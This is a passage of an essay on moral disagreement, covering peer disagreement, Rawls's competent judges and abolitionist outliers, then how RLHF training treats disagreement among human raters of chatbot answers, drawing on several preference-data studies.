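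Boespflug's results weaken the claim that ethicists disagree about everything, and they show that people with different theories can reach the same verdict. But a majority may share a bias, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one in his surveys. He argues that politics did not predict people's answers well, which is true for some questions, such as background checks for gun buyers. But politics apparently did predict answers about assisted death, which only 21 percent of the conservatives in the larger survey thought permissible. The figure in the smaller survey was 67 percent, but that survey included so few conservatives that one or two people could have changed the figure a great deal.

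*Bioethicists Today* also found that bioethicists' general moral commitments predict their views on particular issues. This is what we would expect if their disagreements came from differences of theory, though people may choose a theory because it supports verdicts they already accept.

### The order of the cases

Philosophers may also be less careful judges than their training suggests. In experiments published in 2012 and 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other people pairs of moral cases in different orders. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man in front of it. People tend to think worse of diverting the trolley if they have just read about pushing the man. The order affected the philosophers as much as everyone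 else. In the later experiments, the effect was no smaller among those who called themselves experts on the question or said they already had a stable opinion, and asking people to stop and reflect did not reduce it.

The order in which someone reads two cases doesn't affect whether either act is right, so almost anyone would count being swayed by it as a shortcoming. Leiter's argument works best if philosophers' disagreements are free of such errors, and these experiments suggest that some are not. But the experiments help realists only a little. The same errors could affect philosophers' agreements, which makes Boespflug's majorities less impressive too. An order effect also seems too small to explain why Kantians and utilitarians have disagreed for two centuries, since each side has read the other's cases many times and in different orders.

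### Why no study settles it

To find out how much disagreement is radical, researchers would need to remove every shortcoming from a group of people and see who still disagreed. Even if this were possible, they would have to agree on what counts as a shortcoming. Everyone would include bad logic and missing facts, but not necessarily strong emotion. Brink would include a lack of systematic reflection, but descriptions of how to reflect are vague, and philosophers disagree about whether reflective equilibrium is the right method.

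The list also depends on moral views. A southerner from a culture of honour might say that a northerner who feels nothing when a stranger insults him lacks a kind of moral perception. The northerner could call the southerner's anger a distortion. Each would then blame their disagreement on a defect in the other, and each would need evidence of that defect besides the other's supposedly wrong view.

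The conditions can also be too ideal. If ideal inquirers know everything, including which acts are right, they will agree, but only because the definition requires it. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's claim that fully competent people accept the fixed points is true by definition in much the same way. If the conditions are weak enough for actual people to meet, it is clearer that disagreement could persist.

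Outward signs of radical disagreement don't settle whether it would survive full information and good reasoning. *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement* (Lyreskog, Wilkinson and Atuire, 2025) lists seven marks of such disagreement. One is that the dispute would resist resolution even in ideal conditions, which nobody can observe. Some of the others are easier to see, such as intense emotion, growing polarisation and censure that limits public discussion. But a realist would say that these make people reason badly, and would expect the dispute to ease without them.

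Boyd's prediction looks too optimistic, because Barrett and colleagues found that people who agree about the facts of a case often judge it differently. The opposite view, that better thinking would resolve almost no moral disputes, fits badly with the majorities among ethicists. Some disagreement would probably survive, most likely about general theory and about how to rank values that both sides accept, but nobody can say how much.

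### Permanent disagreement without relativism

If two people would disagree forever with no failing on either side, it is tempting to conclude that each is right by their own standards. Davis, in *An Alternative to Relativism*, argues that this does not follow. He defends a view he calls divergentism, which combines three claims:

1. Moral beliefs can be true or false.
2. Their truth is not relative to a person's or a group's standards.
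3. People could disagree about them even if everyone were fully informed, free of cognitive shortcomings, and certain that the others were too.

On this view, at least one of the two doctors holds a false belief, although no amount of evidence or care would reveal which.

Davis assumes one of several theories on which moral claims are true because of human responses, practices or agreements, not because of a world independent of people. On one such theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Epicurus's ancient account of justice as a useful compact is similar. Human practices can leave questions open in a way that the facts about a rock usually don't. Two people might accept the same basic principles but disagree about which rules follow from them, with nothing further to show that either was wrong.

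Davis says several philosophers already hold this view without saying so. He cites Ronald Dworkin, who thought hard legal cases have right answers even though judges may disagree after considering all the evidence. Davis also argues that relativists need divergentism, because people who share a moral framework can disagree about what it implies. If a relativist says that each person is right according to a second framework, those people can disagree about that one too, and so on without end. The relativist eventually has to allow a disagreement in which nobody has reasoned badly and the two sides are not both right.

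If human responses make moral claims true, and both doctors have responded and reasoned faultlessly, it is hard to say what could make one of them wrong. Davis says that one of them is mistaken, but only in a special sense. Crispin Wright once defended a similar view at length but later gave it up. A traditional realist has an easier answer, which is that one doctor has missed a fact that exists whatever anyone thinks. But the realist must then accept that even the best human inquiry might never find that fact.

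On either account, the oncologist could think her colleague is wrong about the prescription without thinking he has misunderstood anything or reasoned badly. She would still have to decide how confident to be, given that he has as much reason to think she is mistaken.

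## When should a dissenter count as an equal in judgement?

Five friends split a restaurant bill equally and add a 20 percent tip. One works out in her head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. These two have done this many times before, and when their answers differed, each was right equally often. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, thinks each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely.

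The two friends are epistemic peers, meaning that they are equally well placed, in evidence and ability, to get the question right. Conciliation is the view that people should become less confident when they learn that a peer disagrees. Steadfastness is the view that they may sometimes stay as confident as they were. If conciliation is right and the oncologist and the palliative-care physician are peers about morality, each should seriously doubt a view they have defended for ten years.

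### Why give a peer equal weight?

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) defines your peer on a question as someone you think would be as likely as you to be mistaken if the two of you disagreed about it. Other philosophers define peers as people with the same evidence who are equally intelligent, careful and honest. You can think someone meets that second definition and still not count them as a peer by Elga's.

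Elga defends conciliation with an example about horse races. Suppose two friends initially think they are equally good at seeing which horse finishes first. They disagree about a hundred races, and one of them is 70 percent confident each time that she is right. She should then expect to have been right about 70 of the races, and conclude that she is the better judge. She would reach that conclusion without being told who won any of them, just by comparing her verdicts with her friend's and assuming that most of the mistakes were his.

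Thomas Kelly defended a steadfast view on which the right response depends on who has assessed the evidence correctly. If each share really is $43, the friend who got $43 reasoned well and the other did not, so she may keep her answer. But this doesn't help her much, because a correct calculation and a careless one can feel the same to the person doing them. Conciliation faces what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a worry about self-defeat. Capable philosophers reject conciliation, so its supporters seem committed by their own view to doubting it.

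Christensen argues against the idea that both parties can keep their opinions and agree that each is reasonable. He imagines two doctors who have shared all their evidence about a gravely ill patient. They favor rival diagnoses, each with 65 percent confidence, and the first doctor's diagnosis calls for an excruciating treatment. Christensen thinks this doctor can't admit that his colleague's opinion is just as well supported and then order the treatment merely because his own opinion is different.

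A person may still discount an answer that seems absurd. If you think your share of a modest dinner is $28 and your friend says $280, Elga agrees that you should trust your own answer, because you would have said beforehand that an answer one of you finds insane is probably wrong. But if your friend finds $28 equally insane, and each of you has been right in half of past disputes of this kind, you are again equally likely to be right. The palliative physician may find the lethal prescription outrageous, and the oncologist may find his refusal just as outrageous, but neither knows how often such reactions have been right.

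### No calculator for morality

The friends know their track records because someone can check a bill with a calculator, but nobody could compile a similar record for the two doctors.

In 2008, Sarah McGrath used this difference to argue that people lack knowledge about the moral questions they argue over most. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. You do not know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are.
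2. Your beliefs about hotly contested moral questions, such as capital punishment and eating meat, are in this position.
3. So those beliefs do not amount to knowledge.

The second step is the controversial one. People who disagree about global warming can consult climate scientists, whose expertise most people can recognise. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, quotes McGrath's reply to the suggestion that we could consult moral experts too, which is that we have no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy", on who usually gets moral questions right. Studying ethics does not settle who the experts are either. McGrath thinks that good moral training might consist in taking courses on both sides of divisive issues, but might equally well consist in being raised by virtuous people who seldom argue about them.

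If one dissenter could always destroy knowledge, the argument would rule out even knowing that the Earth is more than a second old, since someone somewhere has probably denied it. McGrath answers that the distribution of opinion is evidence. If nearly everyone who has considered a question disagrees with one person, they have some reason to suspect that person is mistaken, however clever that person is. Error theorists therefore do not stop other people from knowing that it is wrong to torture someone for fun. But in 2011, McGrath wrote that a single person could be enough to make a belief controversial in her sense, if you have no more reason to suspect that person of error than yourself. Sherman thinks the two statements conflict and prefers the earlier one.

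If the distribution of opinion matters, the argument covers fewer questions than McGrath expected, because surveys have found clear majorities among ethicists on several of her examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that her conclusion is also modest, because she argues that people lack knowledge now, not that they could never acquire it.

Other critics attack the second step. King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, argues that McGrath gives it too little support and that it is probably false. Sherman shows how strange it would be to treat everyone as an equal judge. He sees nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, though he isn't sure. A Gallup poll found that a large majority of Americans thought it wrong, so if he counted every American as an equal judge, he would have to become highly confident that it is wrong. If he also counted people from the past,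 he might have to ask whether most of them accepted slavery.

*Conciliating to avoid moral scepticism* (2023) argues that we need other people's agreement to justify much of our confidence in our moral beliefs. If we count their agreement as support, we must, by symmetry, also take their disagreement seriously.

### Rawls's competent judges

Even without checking anyone's answers, we might be able to identify good judges by how they reach them. John Rawls tried to do this in his first published article, "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* explains that he wanted to describe a general method of moral decision making rather than analyse what moral words mean. His method starts from the judgements of competent moral judges, who have these traits:

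- They have at least normal intelligence. Rawls did not set the standard higher, because he thought ordinary people could have moral insight as well as brilliant ones.
- They know what an average intelligent person could be expected to know about the world and about the results of common actions, and they know the facts of the case.
- They are reasonable. They use the standards of inductive logic to decide what to believe, look for reasons for and against each course of action, reconsider their opinions when they hear new arguments, and try to allow for their own biases.
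- They have a sympathetic knowledge of the human interests in conflict, either from their own lives or by imagining what those interests mean to other people.

The list doesn't require any particular verdict, and Rawls did not allow a judge to be counted as competent because of the content of his judgements or the principles he accepts. He wanted to test moral principles by asking whether they fit what competent judges think. If accepting a principle made someone competent, every principle would pass this test. Rawls also wanted to exclude ideologies that reserve moral insight for one race or class.

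Rawls ruled out defining competence by the moral views a judge holds, but Cuneo and Shafer-Landau make accepting the moral fixed points part of full competence. Nobody can use their standard to pick neutral judges for a dispute about one of those claims, because anyone who rejects the claim already falls short of full competence.

Rawls avoided the obvious circularity, but his list may still favour one moral outlook. Suppose a devout man believes that God has revealed how people should live, and that it would be a sin to reconsider. He fails the test of reasonableness before he judges any case. Or suppose a woman thinks that morality is mainly about purity or honour. Rawls requires her to approach a case as a conflict between human interests, but she might say that an act can be wrong even when it affects nobody's interests. He also says that judges should not measure the worth of other people's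 interests by their own preferences. This is good advice, but it is already a small piece of moral theory. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, similarly complains that Rawls's results were more doctrinaire than his method should have allowed.

Sherman proposes a test for which traits are fair to require. He suggests that we may claim an advantage over our opponents if nearly everyone who has thought about it agrees that it is one, if our opponents would probably have to admit this on reflection, and if we can explain why they have not noticed that they lack it. He thinks open-mindedness qualifies. People who refuse to consider other views will almost certainly keep their mistakes, and the devout man presumably thinks this is true of people who hold other faiths dogmatically.

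By this standard, Rawls's requirements about facts, logic and bias look fair, since meeting them would help someone judge almost any subject. Part of the requirement of sympathy also looks fair, because even someone who thinks that other things matter too would find it hard to defend judging what happens to people without knowing what it is like for them. The further demand that a judge weigh everyone's interests impartially is harder to defend as neutral.

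Both doctors have all the traits Rawls required of a competent judge. He expected competent judges to disagree sometimes. He used only stable judgements, those that competent judges at different times and places had by and large made in similar cases. If the judges were badly split, he set all their judgements aside. His 1951 method therefore treats the two doctors as equals but gives no answer about the lethal prescription.

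### Ann and Beth

Elga thinks conciliation seldom requires people to give up their moral and political convictions, because opponents seldom have to count each other as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so even if she sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about that too. Although Beth is as clever and honest as Ann, Ann does not count her as a peer on this question by Elga's definition.

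People usually treat advice this way. If a friend has been wrong about the last ten restaurants she recommended, we discount what she says about the eleventh. But we know she was wrong because we ate at those restaurants, whereas Ann has checked Beth's record only against Ann's own opinions. One could object that Ann has no right to assume those opinions are correct, and that she should instead treat the whole cluster of questions as one large disagreement and ask how likely Beth is to be right about all of it.

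Elga replies that this question has no answer. Once Ann sets aside her views on souls, rights and the rest, too little of her moral outlook remains for her to have a definite opinion about whether Beth is a good judge of morality. She might still think that Beth is good at mathematics, but whether she thinks mathematical ability predicts moral insight depends partly on the moral views she has set aside. So Ann has no basis for calling Beth a peer, and conciliation does not require her to suspend judgement.

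The reply protects Ann from having to suspend judgement, but it gives her no independent reason to think she is the better judge. Beth can use the same argument about Ann. The result also depends on how people draw the boundaries of a dispute. A man who wanted to ignore his critics could tie each of their objections to a larger disagreement and then say that he and they share no common ground. Elga says everyone should listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, but he accepts that in practice people will defer most to those who already share their views.

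The two doctors have less justification for dismissing each other's judgement than Ann and Beth do, because the doctors agree about most other cases. Elga concedes that when people share much of their outlook and disagree about only a few linked issues, they may have to give each other's opinions significant weight.

### How much doubt is left?

Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, uses this point to set a general limit on the sceptical argument. She compares three people who disagree with you about abortion: a friend who agrees with you about every other moral question, a political opponent who disagrees about many, and a homicidal sociopath who disagrees about all of them. She thinks the friend should worry you most, because only the friend shares enough of your views to give you independent grounds for calling them a peer.

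But you may also have no independent grounds for thinking that you are more reliable than the sociopath. Vavova distinguishes two rules that a conciliationist could adopt. Under the strict rule, you should revise your opinion unless you have good independent reason to think that you are the better judge. Under the more lenient rule, you should revise it only if you have good independent reason to think that the other person is at least as good a judge. If someone disagreed with you about everything, you would have no undisputed beliefs from which to argue that you were the better judge, and the strict rule would require you to doubt all your beliefs. Vavova therefore chooses the lenient rule.

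Kieran Setiya objects that this only replaces one kind of scepticism with another. He thinks that if there is no fact about how reliable the sociopath is, there should be no fact about how confident you ought to be. Vavova answers that conciliation is a rule only about the evidence you get when someone you have reason to trust disagrees with you. Without such evidence, your confidence should depend on your other evidence. That seems right, but it means that conciliation gives others no reason to move towards a dissenter whose outlook is very different from everyone else's, however good their judgement is.

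Vavova concludes that we need not doubt basic moral beliefs, such as that pain is bad. Nearly everyone shares them, and we have little reason to count anyone who rejects them as a peer. On harder questions we may have to suspend judgement, but Vavova thinks we should have been cautious about those anyway, because the evidence is unclear and people often have a personal or political stake in the answer. The number of peers who agree with you also matters, so you may stay more confident if 70 out of 100 agree than if they split evenly.

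Vavova thinks that friends who agree about many moral matters but not about euthanasia should probably suspend judgement, and the two doctors are very much like them. Sticker (2017), in *Peer-Disagreement about Restaurant Bills and Abortion*, suggests that they have reason to be less worried because we often do not know what another person counts as evidence about an ethical question. Strangers may not know this about each other, but after ten years of argument the doctors know each other's evidence fairly well. Each should be less confident than before they met, though they can still act on the view they find better supported.

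A moral realist could say that the doctors are not peers because one of them has the special ability Tolhurst suggested for detecting moral truth. But even if the ability exists, it does not help the doctors. Each could claim to have it, and they could test the claim only by checking whose moral judgements were true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tolhurst thought the case for the ability depended on whether a realist theory that included it explained things better overall than its rivals. Such a theory might justify believing that some people have the ability without showing who they are.

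### Reasonable people who go on disagreeing

Rawls later came to think that competent judges would always disagree about some important questions. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he described "the burdens of judgment", which are causes of disagreement that affect people even when they reason well and in good faith. They all apply to the doctors' dispute:

- The evidence is complex and conflicting, as with the Dutch figures on assisted death.
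- People who agree about which considerations matter can weigh them differently. Both doctors care about relieving pain and about protecting vulnerable patients.
- Concepts such as dignity and abandonment are vague, so people have to use judgement in hard cases.
- People's experiences affect how they weigh evidence and values, and the two doctors have watched different patients die.
- There are moral considerations of different kinds on both sides, and it is hard to compare them.
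- No institution can make room for every value. A hospital may be unable to offer lethal prescriptions and also be a place where no patient ever has to think about them.

Prejudice, self-interest and stupidity cause plenty of disagreement, but Rawls left them off his list of the causes of reasonable disagreement. The list therefore explains how two people can share a concept, reason well and still reach different theories.

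Rawls used the burdens of judgement to argue for toleration, and did not think recognising them should make people doubt their own convictions. On his view, the palliative physician can remain sure that the prescription is wrong and accept that the law should not force that opinion on a colleague who reasonably rejects it. McGrath would say that the physician does not know it is wrong if he has no more reason to suspect his colleague of error than himself. Both could be right, because how sure a person should be is a separate question from what he may impose on others.

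However, the burdens of judgement can't show which side of a dispute is reasonable, because people who defend cruel practices can also say that the evidence is complex and that their experience differs.

### Benjamin Lay and George Fitzhugh

McGrath treats being an outlier as a reason to doubt that someone is a peer. This is a sensible general policy, but some outliers turn out to be right. Benjamin Lay was a Quaker shopkeeper who had lived in Barbados and seen enslaved people starved and beaten. After moving to Pennsylvania, he demanded that Quakers expel members who kept slaves. Many prominent Quakers there owned slaves, and in 1738 Philadelphia's Quakers disowned him. Twenty years later, shortly before he died, they agreed to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and in 1776 they forbade members to own them.

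George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, was a different kind of outlier. Most southern defenders of slavery in the 1850s claimed it suited black people because they were inferior. Fitzhugh argued that slavery was the best condition for most white workers too. He said factory workers were worse off than slaves because masters had to feed slaves who were old or sick. Few southerners adopted this view, and hardly anyone holds it now.

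Judging the two men by their manner would have favoured Fitzhugh, who read his opponents' work and travelled to Connecticut in 1855 to lecture to an audience that mostly disagreed with him. Lay called slave-keepers apostates and once ran a sword through a hollowed-out book, splashing the Quakers around him with fake blood. He was not open to the possibility that slavery was acceptable, so he might have failed Rawls's test of reasonableness. Ann's way of assessing Beth would also have failed, because Lay refused to eat meat or use sugar made by slaves and opposed the death penalty, so a slave-owning Quaker could have said that he was wrong about nearly every related question.

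Other evidence available at the time favoured the abolitionists. King argued that they had good reason to think that money from the slave trade had distorted their opponents' moral judgement, and McGrath accepted this in 2011. The argument does not rely on any view about slavery, because people already knew that money distorts judgement on other subjects. Lay gained nothing from his position and lost his membership because of it, whereas Fitzhugh was defending an institution that made his neighbours rich.

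Lay also knew more about how enslaved people lived than most Pennsylvanians did, and he could appeal to the golden rule, which his fellow Quakers already accepted. If slavery was good for workers, as Fitzhugh's theory held, some free workers should have wanted it. Abraham Lincoln noted in the 1850s that people had written volumes praising slavery, but that nobody ever asked to enjoy its benefits by becoming a slave.

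None of these signs is conclusive. A person can sacrifice a great deal for a mistaken cause, and someone who profits from a practice can be right about it. Sherman argues that people have usually resisted new moral ideas for too long, which is a reason to suspect defenders of the status quo. But he also notes that many new moral ideas have caught on for a generation and then disappeared, and nobody in 1738 could have known that Lay's would last. Its survival isn't an independent check either, since we call him vindicated because we agree with him. We would need some other reason to think our judgement is better than that of the Quakers who expelled him.

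One reason is that Lay's Quaker critics counted only some of the opinions that mattered. Sherman points out that the surviving defences of slavery come mostly from powerful people, and that slaves were often the majority in places that practised it. They certainly were in Barbados. If Lay's critics had counted the slaves' opinions too, he might not have been an outlier.

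## Why do raters of AI systems disagree about moral questions?

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge the chatbots' answers, then train the chatbots on those judgements. Suppose the oncologist and the palliative-care physician both do this work. They see a message from a man who says his dying mother wants a lethal prescription and asks whether it would be wrong to help her get one. Answer A says that helping could be an act of love and explains the legal steps. Answer B says that he should not help and suggests a hospice. The oncologist chooses A and the palliative-care physician chooses B. A third rater, distracted by the television, also chooses B. The company sees only which answer each rater clicked, so it can't distinguish the physician's judgement from the distracted rater's click.

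### From clicks to a trained system

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has four steps:

1. Raters compare two answers to the same message and choose the better one. By convention only one person judges each pair, according to Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, though some projects ask several.
2. If several people judged a pair, the developers combine their judgements, often by majority vote.
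3. The developers fit a reward model, a second AI model that learns from these choices to give any answer a score.
4. They train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

For the third step, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model gives answer A the score a and answer B the score b, it predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

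1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. The developers adjust the model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

Suppose 100 people judge the two answers to the man's question, and 60 choose A. If the developers keep all 100 choices, the best fit for this pair gives A a lead of about 0.4. If they keep only the majority's choice, they record the 60-40 split the same way as a unanimous vote, and the fit for this pair keeps improving as A's lead grows.

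### Where dissent counts as error

Even with all 100 choices, the formula attributes the split to chance. It describes 100 interchangeable raters who each have a 40 percent chance of choosing B, and it cannot represent 40 people who would choose B every time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the usual assumption as a fixed underlying preference plus noise that averages out as more clicks come in.

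Developers can also remove disagreement before they train a model on the ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts how OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, a language model it trained with RLHF in 2022. OpenAI tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75 percent of the time. This suited the researchers' purpose, since they said openly that they were training the model on their own preferences. But the screening could exclude careful people with a different moral outlook as well as careless ones. The chipmaker Nvidia left out examples with high disagreement among raters when it first released its preference dataset HelpSteer2.

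Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested what reward models learn when raters disagree. They trained one on majority labels from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. The model gave its preferred answer an average probability of 79 percent for pairs on which no rater had opposed the majority, and 80 percent for pairs that had divided the raters. Training on every individual choice lowered these figures to 67 and 66 percent, so the model was less confident overall, but its confidence still did not distinguish contested pairs from uncontested ones.

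Finished chatbots also match human judgements poorly where people are divided. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. For each dilemma, the researchers asked ten language models for as many verdicts as people had given, then compared the models' share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share. The two shares were close where nearly everyone agreed. Where people split almost evenly, the share from OpenAI's models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points, often because the models repeated the same verdict.

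Models' answers differ more from people's on contested questions partly because of arithmetic. A model that always answers "acceptable" will be 5 points off when 95 percent of people give that answer, and 50 points off when half do. But the models that Russo and colleagues tested also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. The models' ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 82 percent of all the values in their reasons, compared with 35 percent for people's ten most common. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in decisions about scarce organs, where models seem to agree with people in clear cases and diverge sharply in contested ones. Neither result shows that the rating process is to blame, and newer models have since replaced those in the Russo study, which included GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini.

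### What the raters were disagreeing about

Zhang and colleagues also asked why raters disagreed. Raters preferred different answers in 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs on which nobody felt strongly. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted the causes into ten types, grouped into four classes. One disagreement could have several causes.

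| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | The answers read the request differently | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
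| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or nonsense in an answer | 14% | 24% |

They concluded that most of the disagreements came from individual preferences rather than mistakes. This was an important correction, but few of the disagreements were moral. A preference for short answers, for example, doesn't imply a different moral theory. Some of the cases involving refusals come closest to a moral dispute. In one, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer listed some while the other said there were none.

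Making raters choose one answer can also make them appear to disagree when they don't, since two raters who would be happy with either answer may pick different ones. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, therefore let 20 Malaysian participants accept as many answers as they liked. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts, many of them about local customs, religion or history. On 79 percent of the prompts, a majority approved at least two answers, so keeping only the top answer would have discarded at least one other that most raters accepted. One of the paper's examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

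Participants accepted about 65 percent of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at that rate at random, about 80 percent of the prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers, which is close to the 79 percent observed. The result shows that people often accept more than one answer, but it can't show that the answers reflect different outlooks. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of different outlooks, because some participants defended a losing answer on coherent practical or cultural grounds.

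The clearest case of competent raters with different theories comes from psychiatry. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to practise with a scoring guide together for 90 minutes and then score 360 chatbot responses to invented users in distress. The reliability of their scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities they rated, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about responses to hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about responses to attention deficit disorder.

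In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different priority. One asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Another worried that safe but cold responses would make a person close the chat and not try again. The third thought a chatbot cannot know a user's culture or circumstances, and gave high marks for "boundaries" only when the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

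The disagreement between these two psychiatrists looks like a difference of theory rather than a difference in what they mean by "boundaries". If they stopped using the word, they could easily agree on which responses contained a reminder, but they would still disagree about whether a chatbot ought to give one. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such differences are, and more practice might have brought their scores closer together, perhaps by teaching them to apply the guide and set their own views aside.

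Agreement can hide differences of theory too. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 500 short moral scenarios. The raters gave the same verdict in 88 percent of comparisons. When they judged an everyday action wrong, they also picked the principles it violated from a list of ten, including harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect. The average overlap between two raters' choices was 0.42, on a scale from 0 (no principles in common) to 1 (the same principles). It was 0.27 when they judged excuses for not doing a duty. Some of the difference in their choices may come from the list, since breaking a promise to a friend can also be disrespectful and harmful. But raters who condemn the same act for different reasons may well disagree about the next case.

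### Telling carelessness from conviction

A developer can't tell from a dissenting rating alone whether the rater was careless. Researchers have used or proposed several signs of carelessness, but each can mislead.

Attention checks are questions that anyone who reads them will get right. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports that 183 of the 1,410 people recruited for a study of who should get a donated kidney failed at least one. A rater who is watching television would probably fail one too. But passing a check only shows that someone was reading. A person can read a moral question carefully, still have no view about it, and click an answer only because the task requires one.

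Keswani and colleagues tested how stable people's moral choices are by giving them 60 choices between two patients in each session, over as many as five sessions. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognise them. Among the 404 people who passed the checks and finished at least three sessions, answers to a repeated choice changed 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the choice.

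Participants' choices changed least when seven considerations favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and more when the split was more even. People who weighed more factors were less stable, as were people who took longer, though to a smaller extent. This looks more like being torn than being careless. Other participants came to rely on fewer factors over time, which could mean that they were tired or that they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that it is impossible to tell which from the choices alone.

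Some instability is harder to defend. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a routine greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. It is hard to believe that this person was torn about it. But stability doesn't prove understanding, since the trainee who uses "wrong" to mean "illegal" would give the same answers every week.

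One possible sign of a rater's competence is consistency across related cases. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17 percent of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. But one researcher decided how the pairs should compare, and a rater may see a difference that the researcher missed.

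Ghafouri and colleagues then gave each rater an inconsistency score. They compared how much a rater's scores varied among requests that shared a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied in random groups of that rater's scores. They report that removing the more inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of requests. But in the simulated panels of five described in their appendix, only 17 of the 150 verdicts (11 percent) changed when the panels were limited to the more consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when they were limited to the less consistent half. The 18.6 percent seems to come from adding the two counts together.

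The smaller number would still matter if the people removed had been careless, but a low consistency score does not show that they were. Raters who judge by theme get higher scores. A rater who gives 90 to every request that mentions self-harm looks more consistent than one who gives 10 to a worried parent and 90 to someone asking for a method, though the second rater may have read more carefully. The less consistent half also rated requests about 13 points lower for harm on average, so removing them may have removed a more permissive outlook as well as some noise.

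Raters who dissent have a little in common, which suggests that their dissent is not pure noise. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had encountered more abuse online tended to score requests as more harmful, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to score them as less harmful. These and other traits explained about 2 percent of the variation in scores, or 7 percent when the analysis included combinations of traits. Individual habits may be more informative than group membership. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) describes a language model that got better at predicting how particular people would label the moral content of texts after it learned each person's pattern, which it could not have done if their disagreements were random.

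Agreement with others can be a misleading sign of competence. A lone dissenter may have good reasons, and Benjamin Lay must have seemed like a lone dissenter to the Quakers who disowned him. A group may also agree because its members share a distortion. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters who work under the same stressful conditions, such as long exposure to disturbing material, might all start to prefer the same kinds of answer. Their distorted ratings would then pass as reliable in checks for agreement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data yet showing that this happens.

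On "boundaries", the strictest of the three psychiatrists gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2 out of 5. A quality check could easily have flagged this as someone clicking the same button to finish early, but the interview showed that the psychiatrist had a standard that hardly any response met. The reasons raters give can also mislead, because people can make them up afterwards, and articulate people are better at it. The interviews took place after the scoring, so they don't prove that each psychiatrist had the stated priority in mind while scoring.

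A rater with a considered view should change it when a fact it depends on turns out to be false. The closest experiment tested judgments about language rather than morality. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four people to label 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and to explain each label. At least a month later, the same four people judged all the explanations, including their own, with the names removed. They stood by 89 percent of their own explanations. But for 38 percent of the pairs, at least one label was an error in the later judgment of the people who had given it. So disagreement on the same task can include both real differences and mistakes, and people can often identify their own mistakes.

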